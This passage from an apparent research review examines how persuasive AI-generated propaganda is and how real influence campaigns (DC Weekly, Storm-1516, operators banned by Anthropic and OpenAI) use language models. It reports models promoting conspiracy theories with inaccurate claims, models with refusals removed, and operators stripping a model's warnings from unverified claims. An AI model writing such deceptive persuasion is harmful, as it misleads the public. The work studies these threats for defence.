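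Other studies ask people whether a text seems persuasive or credible, which is easier than measuring whether it changes their beliefs. But a reader who already agrees with an article may rate it highly without changing any belief, and another may find it clumsy but still believe its main claim afterwards. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, warn that such ratings may overestimate persuasion. The trust ratings for Grover's rewritten propaganda have the same limitation.

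Studies also report effects in different units. Some count the people who agree, some average people's positions on a scale from 0 to 100, and some divide the change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report one effect in several ways. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued about universal basic income moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. That is about 12% of the distance from one end of the scale to the other, but in a hypothetical vote it would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. Many people were evidently close to the line between support and opposition, so a modest average change was enough to switch a lot of them from one side to the other.

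### Covert propaganda against GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, is the most direct comparison with real propaganda, but it tested GPT-3, a model from 2020. The researchers took six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with the Russian or Iranian state. The articles were 151 to 308 words long and dealt with drone strikes, sanctions, the war in Syria and the wall on the US–Mexico border. GPT-3 wrote three new articles on each topic. The researchers gave it a sentence or two from the original to supply the main point, and propaganda on unrelated topics to show the style. They discarded outputs only if they were too long or too short.

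The researchers then wrote a one-sentence thesis for each topic, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the border wall. Several of these theses were false or debatable. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults each gave their opinion on four of the theses without reading anything about them, which supplied the control data. They then read one article on each of the other two topics and gave their opinion on those theses.

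| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the thesis | Effect, in percentage points | Effect relative to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% | | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 | 100% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 | 83% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 | 92% |
| GPT-3, with edited instructions | 46.4% | 22.0 | 96% |
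| GPT-3, with edited instructions, best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 | 123% |

Articles that GPT-3 wrote with almost no human help were about five-sixths as persuasive as the human-written originals. Most were about as persuasive as the originals, but a few weak ones lowered the average. The effects were similar across political and demographic groups.

With a little human work, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals. When a reader removed the two articles out of 18 that never made the intended claim, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. The same was true when the researchers kept all the articles but gave GPT-3 better-written examples and a clear thesis of their own.

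The last row of the table needs more caution because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey answers to identify the best article on each topic. To do the same, a propagandist would need to test articles on readers or be a good judge of what would work. Picking the highest of three uncertain results also favours articles that did well partly by luck. The originals didn't have this advantage because there was only one per topic.

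The human-written articles were a modest standard for comparison. They contained typing and grammatical errors, perhaps because the writers were not native speakers, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. A skilled native writer might have beaten GPT-3 more clearly. People also chose what GPT-3 should argue, so the experiment compared how well people and GPT-3 wrote up a message and did not test whether a model can choose an effective one.

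Goldstein and colleagues point out a possible bias in GPT-3's favour. They gave it what they took to be each article's main point, then measured whether readers agreed with that point. If they had misread an original article, its real message might have persuaded readers without affecting the score. As a check, they asked readers about credibility and writing style, and GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the originals on both. GPT-3's articles could therefore probably pass among existing propaganda, but these ratings can't rule out the bias, because readers can find an article credible without changing their minds.

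### Tweets and political messages

GPT-3 also did well with very short texts. Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people in five countries true and false tweets, some written by GPT-3 and some by Twitter users. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises the experiment and reports that participants could not tell which tweets a machine had written. Their average score for recognising false tweets was 0.92 when a person had written them and 0.89 when GPT-3 had. The paper infers from this that GPT-3 was better at misinforming people. But the difference is small, and the participants knew they were looking for falsehoods. The test measured how well they recognised false tweets, not whether the tweets changed their beliefs.

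*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) later tested a stronger model, GPT-4, against political consultants. Its 4,955 American participants, split almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, read messages of under 200 words for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. Eight consultants wrote 18 of the messages. GPT-4 wrote the others, either with no assigned identity or while playing a partisan Democrat or Republican.

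GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive overall when it played a partisan of the reader's own party than when it had no role. The imitation may have been poor, since readers correctly identified the party it was playing only 46% of the time. The researchers had also told it to avoid open signs of party loyalty, which a real influence operation might well use.

When GPT-4 was not given a role, it beat the consultants by 3.0 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the three positions and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. Its advantage was limited to messages associated with the American right. It led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 points when arguing for deportations and 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates. GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly on the opposite side of each issue.

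All eight consultants were Democrats, so they may have been worse at writing right-leaning messages, which argued for things they did not believe. They do not seem to have put noticeably less effort into these messages, which were about as long as their left-leaning ones. The left-leaning messages are the fairer comparison, and GPT-4 matched the consultants there. But the consultants were working in an unfamiliar format, and they may normally develop a message in a team over weeks or months.

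Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including the GPT-3 propaganda experiment. They measured the difference in persuasiveness between models and people using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The combined result was 0.02 in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so any average difference was small.

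The studies behind this average disagreed with one another, and about 76% of the variation in their results was more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several features of the studies together, models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages. That analysis had only 12 results, so the difference could easily be a coincidence. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, just before much larger experiments on conversation appeared.

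### Why models do better in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52% (3.6 points). These figures imply that a written message from either model shifted people's views by about 7 points and a conversation by about 10.

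That experiment had no human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The best persuaders in most of the human groups won prizes of up to £1,000. Participants discussed a UK policy by text with a person or a model, without being told which. The table shows how far each human group moved participants compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the models moved them, in points on a 100-point scale.

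| Human persuaders | Their effect | The models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Online workers who did well in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. During coaching, they could practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place. The models also did better than canvassers from a fundraising firm in a test with real money, persuading people to give 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity.

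Speed accounted for most of the difference. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. Models limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced the checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

Somebody writing a propaganda article can look things up, revise, and spend a day on it. The human persuaders could not even paste in prepared text, because the researchers had disabled pasting to stop them from using AI. So the models' lead in conversation is not evidence that they write better articles. It is more relevant to campaigns that answer people individually, where a human team could not realistically write everybody a long, detailed reply.

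### Size, training and accuracy

In the 77,000-person experiments, larger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, so later training can matter more than size.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This made the open-weight models they tested 2.3 points more persuasive on average. A small model with eight billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an unmodified version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A propagandist would therefore not necessarily need access to the largest models.

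Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Giving models information about a participant, such as their initial opinion and reasons or their age and political party, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Psychological strategies such as storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than facts, and some did worse than the simple instruction.

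Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Where training or instructions made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate. In the experiments with debaters, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one).

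Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These correlations do not show that falsehoods work better than facts, but they give little reason to expect readers to discount false claims. A propagandist who doesn't care about accuracy can add claims without checking them.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested falsehoods more directly. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to talk with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

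| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only truthful arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In most cases the models could promote a theory about as effectively as they could refute it, and GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. GPT-5.2, however, tried to promote the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

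Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced the share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%. The model also declined to argue for the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in about 15% of conversations. Belief in the theories still rose a little overall, because the model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context. A detector cannot spot this technique, called card stacking, from the text alone.

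Two further results are more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected GPT-4o's false claims immediately after the model, without safeguards, had argued for a theory, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the four newer models, Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and say whether they would publish it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion of people willing to publish a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Claude and Grok raised that proportion by only about 9 points when they argued for the theory, and this increase could have been chance. People may be more careful about what they publish than about what they privately believe, although nobody in the experiment published anything.

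The experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether a person would have promoted the theories equally well. They also left out convinced believers and firm sceptics, who might have been harder to persuade.

### Does the laboratory overstate the influence?

Participants in these experiments were paid to read the messages. Outside an experiment, most people would scroll past a propaganda article or never come across it. An article that raised agreement by 19 percentage points among its readers, as GPT-3's did, but reached one person in a hundred would raise agreement in the whole population by about 0.2 points, even if every reader were as attentive as a survey participant.

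The topic also matters. Few Americans could have had a settled opinion about whether Saudi Arabia would pay for a border wall, so one article might easily change their answer. Some of that change may reflect memory of the article more than a new political view. But large effects also occur on familiar topics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study of voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which conversations with a model had several times the effect of a typical political advertisement.

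Effects also fade. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Five to ten months after the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the propaganda experiment, Goldstein and colleagues measured opinions only straight after respondents read the articles. They then told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might be false, so a later survey would have measured the combined effect of the article and the warning.

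The evidence on current models comes mostly from conversations, while the main comparison with real propaganda articles used a model from 2020. The survey in *Generative propaganda* is closer to real practice because it compares articles that a Russian-linked site published before and after it began using AI.

Sceptics argue that these gaps are large enough to change the conclusion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models can persuade people but thinks it may be much harder to turn that ability into real influence. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that if campaigns and intelligence agencies already had superhuman persuaders, the effects ought to be visible, and finds no evidence of them. This argument is stronger against claims of enormous influence than modest influence, because a real campaign has no control group and a shift of a point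 or two could easily go unnoticed. In an article for The Debrief, Hanks quotes Goldstein making a similar point about propaganda, warning against assuming that a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

The best experimental evidence for the sceptics comes from Velez and colleagues. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they told it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. In the same experiment, the chatbot's single open conversation with other participants had about ten times the effect.

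This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never encountered it, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. To estimate the effect on people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people exposed to it (51 percentage points). The result, 0.068 standard deviations, is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

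Secrecy also had a downside, because participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

These figures can't be used to estimate what a propaganda campaign would achieve, because a propaganda article differs from a chatbot that occasionally mentions a policy. The participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. But the experiment shows that a paid conversation can be a poor predictor of influence in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues add that even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

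Goldstein and colleagues argue that their experiment may understate the danger because it measured the effect of only one article. A propagandist could use a model to produce many articles that make the same point in different words, and readers might take them for independent sources.

The available evidence does not suggest that the effects of repeated persuasion simply add up. In the chatbot experiment, participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but their opinions did not shift any more. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, but its influence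 declined over repeated interactions, while the humans' influence did not.

Both experiments repeated messages from one partner, so neither tested what happens when several apparently unrelated websites carry the same story. Cheap text could increase a campaign's reach without making any article more convincing. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that propagandists could put the time and money this saves into fake accounts and more credible-looking news sites.

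## Does generated propaganda resemble what real influence campaigns publish?

A defence that works on laboratory text is useful in practice only if real campaigns publish similar text. The propaganda that researchers generate with language models is worded at least roughly like real propaganda, in that both are emotional and one-sided. The bigger differences are beyond the individual article, because real campaigns mix a few invented stories into a great deal of ordinary news, and their operators put much of their effort into fake institutions, fake accounts and ways of reaching an audience.

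### Propaganda written to order

Jose and colleagues compared generated and human-written propaganda one technique at a time. They took 1,000 news articles, 553 of which their detector had labelled propaganda, and used a small version of GPT-4o to reduce each to a short thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia planned to cut oil production to steady prices. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 then wrote articles from these theses, some as propaganda and some in a neutral style.

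Jose and colleagues trained six classifiers to count techniques, each detecting one common technique in a single sentence. The classifiers had an average F1 of 0.82. Three experts from the research group also annotated 200 of Llama's articles. Their annotations agreed well with the classifier for loaded language, moderately with four others, and poorly with the one for casting doubt, which the researchers then excluded.

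| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | Mistral Small 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as propaganda when asked for propaganda | 99% | 77% | 99% |
| Flagged as propaganda when asked for neutral text | 0% | 14% | 25% |
| Appeals to fear, compared with human propaganda | About 4 times as many | No increase reported | About twice as many |
| Flag-waving, compared with human propaganda | About 3 times as much | More | More |
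| Name-calling, compared with human propaganda | Similar | About a third as much | About half as much |

All three models also used more emotionally loaded language and more exaggeration than the human writers, but two of the three used less name-calling. Training a detector only on Llama's articles would give it too few examples of name-calling.

The classifiers were trained on human-written propaganda, so they can show that a model uses familiar devices, but they would miss any device that only models use. Their mistakes could also inflate the ratios. The flag-waving classifier responds to phrases such as "our state" even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake, and the fear classifier has trouble distinguishing scaremongering from factual reports of danger. Llama and Mistral scored higher than people on flag-waving even in their neutral articles, so part of the difference may come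 from the models' usual phrasing. The human articles came from partisan news websites, whose writing may not resemble that of a covert state campaign.

OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the request to write propaganda, but OpenAI's GPT-4o complied. Jose and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a system instruction, which a developer places ahead of the user's request, to be factual and not produce propaganda. The detector still flagged 99% of its articles. These are older models, but newer ones were just as inconsistent in the conspiracy-theory experiments.

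Further training worked better than instructions. Jose and colleagues built pairs of articles on the same thesis, one propaganda and one non-propaganda, and used them to retrain Llama 3.1 in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning showed the model only the non-propaganda articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to prefer the non-propaganda article in each pair. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) did both at once. The researchers then asked for propaganda on 250 new theses.

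| Version of Llama 3.1 | Flagged as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators who did not know the detector's verdicts read 50 articles from the ORPO-trained model. One judged 49 of them not to be propaganda, and the other judged all 50 not to be. The test used only one wording of the request, so a persistent user might get propaganda more often by trying others. A company that offers a model through its own website could use this kind of training to make misuse harder, but the training would not stop an operator who downloads the original Llama.

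### A Russian-linked site before and after AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and a professional design. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Wack and colleagues had already collected the site's archive for *Generative propaganda*, and they analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

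Until 20 September the site copied stories almost word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and RT, a Russian state outlet. After that it rewrote stories, many from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because the wording no longer matched anything else online, and because one article carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

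Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had been publishing less in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

The range of topics seems to have widened too, though one of the measures is less direct than it looks. For each article, a program estimated what share *p* of the text belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy:

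H = −Σ p log p

Individual articles mixed more topics. Their average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 means an article is entirely about one topic and higher scores mean the text is spread over more topics. A site whose articles each covered a different single topic would still average 0. A second test compared June with October, using a classifier's confidence that a text mentions a given subject. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime, and both increases remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

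The range was probably wider because the operators could start from mainstream news and have a model add the slant, so they no longer needed sources that already shared it. Some articles accidentally included notes from the model that mention a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, or a framing that favours Republicans. Other leaked notes scored source articles for importance, with reasons, so the operators seem to have used AI to help choose stories as well as rewrite them.

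Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 Americans to see whether quality had suffered, using ten articles about the invasion of Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main point. The older ones did so slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases. The result fits the GPT-3 experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, but ten articles per period are too few to rule out a small loss of persuasiveness. Wack also cautioned in an interview with PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the findings come from one campaign and do not carry over to others (Dolan, 2025, *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*).

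For anyone designing a defence, the most important fact about DC Weekly is that nearly all its articles were there to make it look like a newspaper. The site also helped spread more than a dozen entirely fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelenskyy buying yachts. Even if all the fictional stories appeared in those eight months, they would probably make up less than one article in a thousand. A researcher who tested a falsehood detector on 100 random articles from the site would most likely include none of these stories.

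### Leaked instructions in French articles

A later network of sites shows in more detail how operators instruct their models. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compares 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516 with 2,385 articles on similar subjects, published in the same year by the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. Many of the 84 websites imitated real news outlets.

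A checking program flagged about 9% of the campaign's articles, spread over 50 of the 84 sites, as containing text that the operators had evidently not meant to publish. This text included comments on the model's task or source in 115 articles, a claimed identity for the model, such as an expert with decades of experience, in 81, and stray English in 42. Nobody compared the program's findings with human judgements, so these counts are approximate.

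One article ended with a complete checklist of how the model had followed ten editorial instructions. It had to rewrite an existing article in French, keep the people and the substance, write about no one who was absent from the original, and leave out any mention of other media. Several instructions named leaders and institutions to condemn and people to present favourably. The operators were therefore asking for something close to what researchers call restyling, which keeps the story but changes the slant.

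The checklist comes from a single article, but measurements of the whole collection are consistent with it:

| | Newspaper articles | Campaign articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | 32% | 11% |
| Objectivity score (names and other factual details, relative to subjective wording) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Articles sharing over half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |

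The campaign's articles were also vaguer and more negative, and by one measure they grew more negative towards the end. One blamed the French government for neglecting thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening an economic crisis. The exaggeration and appeals to fear match what Jose and colleagues found in propaganda written to order. The vagueness matters for fact-checking systems because vague rewording harmed them most in tests by Leite and colleagues.

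PropaNews and ManyFake both include articles with invented quotations from authorities, whereas the French campaign removed sources. A detector that has learned to flag suspicious experts would find few of them in that campaign's articles, but one that flags missing attribution might do better.

The comparison does not show which of these features come from AI. Icard and colleagues point out that the two collections also differ in authorship, purpose and number of outlets, so human propagandists following the same instructions might have written just as vaguely. The repeated sentences are more useful to defenders than to readers, because they connect sites that pretend to be independent. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes operators who deliberately post one message from many accounts, because people tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly.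 A dataset that treats every article as a separate example cannot represent this repetition.

Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model. Language models tend to change machine-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it, so they had seven models rewrite both collections and measured how similar each new version was to the old:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits / length of the longer text)

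Insikt Group, part of the security company Recorded Future, had already named three Llama 3 models as suspects. These models changed the campaign's articles less than the newspaper's, but so did two related models from the Mistral family. The gap was largest for one of the Mistral models, so the test can't single out Llama. If the campaign used either family, it ran on small open-weight models similar to those in many laboratory studies. Two of the suspected models had also been modified to remove their refusals, and if the campaign used those, the safeguards on commercial models would be irrelevant.

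### What operators use models for besides articles

Companies that run language models can see how operators use them before anything is published. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude, and writing articles was only part of the work:

| Task | What operators had Claude do |
|---|---|
| Planning | Iranian state-aligned institutions produced doctrine manuals, lists of targets and plans for ministers |
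| Managing staff | A Russian operator in the Central African Republic drew up contracts demanding political loyalty, scored employees' articles and asked whom to dismiss |
| Translation | A French advertising company published rewritten news in about 20 languages |
| Running accounts | A Turkish company built a platform with about a thousand fake accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters |
| Conversation | Operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group imitated a real activist, using about 8,400 of his posts, and chatted with his contacts |

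DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, draws on the same cases, including Iranian propagandists who used Claude to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. DiResta judges that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, are less impressed by the quality and call the output "AI slop" in their subtitle. They recall that researchers had expected more sophisticated campaigns, but they found gains in speed and scale.

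The articles in Anthropic's cases resemble those of DC Weekly and the French network. The advertising company ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles. It rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and added political angles to stories that had none. An operator in Bangladesh came closer to the laboratory method of inventing news, producing at least 300 false stories. The operator then turned them into videos for viewers with limited literacy. A text detector would not work on these unless somebody transcribed them.

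Operators also changed how certain claims sounded. In one operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings. The finished text would look more reliable than the first draft, even though nobody had checked the claims.

Some operators leave more of the work to AI. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to open fake accounts and coordinate posts with very little human involvement. The agents ran on Chinese open-weight models, usually with the safeguards switched off. American officials and security researchers described the campaigns to the newspaper, which called them crude.

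Russia's 2016 operation against the US election already mixed formats, so a collection of full-length fake articles would have been a poor sample of it too. At its height, the operation published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. About 400 people produced blogs, memes, comments and invented personas for 470 pages, accounts and groups.

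Company reports have their own bias, because Anthropic selects notable cases rather than typical ones and a company can see only the operators who use its models. The reports therefore leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model privately, as the French network apparently did. They are good evidence of what operators do with commercial models, but they can't show how common each use is.

### Reputation and reach

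In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts in Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel whose index of national sovereignty rated Russia favourably. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and replies that drew attention to the institute's website. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were genuine work stolen from other publications, some of it under the wrong names. The institute also listed famous scholars as its experts, including at least three connected with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Jessica Brandt, a fellow at the council, writes that none of the three had heard of the institute.

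A detector of machine-written text should let those articles through, and a fact-checking system might well find them accurate. The deception was about who was publishing them. Emailing one of the listed experts would have exposed it faster than analysing the text.

Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October borrowed credibility in other ways. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America and an Iranian group that invented journalists. The Russian centre hired local people who seem not to have known whom they were working for, and much of what it published appeared to be their original research, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to make fake leaked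 documents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian group created seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

OpenAI also found that efforts to place false stories in established outlets reached a wider audience than efforts that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI put the Russian operation in the fifth of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which ranks campaigns by how far they spread. The company had not disrupted an operation at that level before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But some of the claimed successes come from the operators' own reports to their superiors, who would have wanted good news.

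Operations without such a route usually stayed small. Anthropic found that most content in its cases attracted little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through state radio and television. The advertising company's 8,913 articles got hardly any response. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described Chinese operators who tried to exploit real local worries about data centres and energy prices. Their content also showed no sign of spreading much beyond their own accounts.

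Influence campaigns may also reach people through chatbots. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked fake video from October 2026 that accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, so people who never saw it could hear the story from a source they trusted.

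Laboratory attacks are therefore a reasonable test for a classifier of persuasion techniques, and for a fact-checking system that must handle slanted or vague wording. Researchers could make them more realistic without much difficulty by starting from genuine news, adding a consistent slant, stripping out the sources, and hiding a few inventions among hundreds of accurate stories. MegaFake's slanted rewrites of legitimate articles, though mislabelled as fake, may be closer to DC Weekly's daily output than most invented news is.

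Even better generated text would lack the reputation and distribution of a real campaign. Researchers need data on websites, accounts and the links between them to test whether a defence detects a stolen byline, a think tank with no real members or 70 newspapers with one owner. The campaigns that Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted among real Telegram channels supply some of this data, but they cover only coordinated posting and did not involve persuading a real editor to print a story.

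## Can generated material help people resist real misinformation?

A reader may see a false story before any detector or fact-checking system has checked it. Inoculation prepares readers in advance, and language models can write useful material for it. In two experiments with American voters, generated warnings lowered belief in false election rumours by about a third to half a point on a scale from 0 to 10, and some of the effect lasted at least a week. Neither experiment compared the model's writing with an expert's. There is much less evidence that people learn to resist misinformation by practising on generated examples.

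### Inoculating against a claim or a technique

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination, which exposes the body to a weakened pathogen so that it can fight off the real one. An inoculation message puts readers on guard with a forewarning, shows them a weakened version of the misleading message, and refutes it. Readers who later meet the full-strength message should already have an answer to it.

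A lesson in resisting misinformation can target a single claim or a technique. Suppose a rumour is about to spread that the town museum opened in 1984, though it opened in 1974. A lesson against the claim would mention the false date and explain that 1984 was the year of the new wing. A lesson against a technique might use "As everybody in town knows, the museum opened in 1984" to show that popularity is not evidence. The lesson against the claim gives readers the correct date but may not help with the next rumour. The lesson against the technique could help with many rumours, but readers still won't know when the museum opened, and they may become suspicious of true statements that use the same technique.

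A lesson about one claim can also protect people against others. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Banas and Rains that found resistance even to arguments the lesson had not mentioned, an effect known as umbrella protection. It also describes a field experiment in which researchers used YouTube ads to show about 5.4 million people 90-second videos on manipulation through emotional language, false choices and scapegoating. In tests in several European countries, shorter videos about election manipulation helped viewers tell manipulative content from other content, but the effects were small (about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations).

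A language model can write the weakened dose of misinformation, the refutation or both, and each carries different risks. A dose that is too convincing may spread the falsehood to people who would never have heard it, and anybody can copy it without the refutation. Readers are supposed to believe the refutation, so a mistake there can mislead them directly, for example by giving voters the wrong deadline. Researchers therefore need to test how readers react to the dose and check the refutation against reliable records.

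### Generated warnings before the 2024 election

In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do both jobs. They gave it articles promoting five false rumours about US elections, along with facts from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal agency that published corrections of election rumours. The rumours concerned widespread voter fraud, fraudulent voter rolls, hacked election technology, fraudulent changes to vote totals after election day, and software failures. All five articles were human-written pieces from Breitbart, a conservative American news site, which the researchers shortened to two or three minutes' reading.

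For each rumour, the model wrote a short inoculation article with a warning, a weakened version of the claim and a refutation. It also wrote a control article about how remote work affects city planning.

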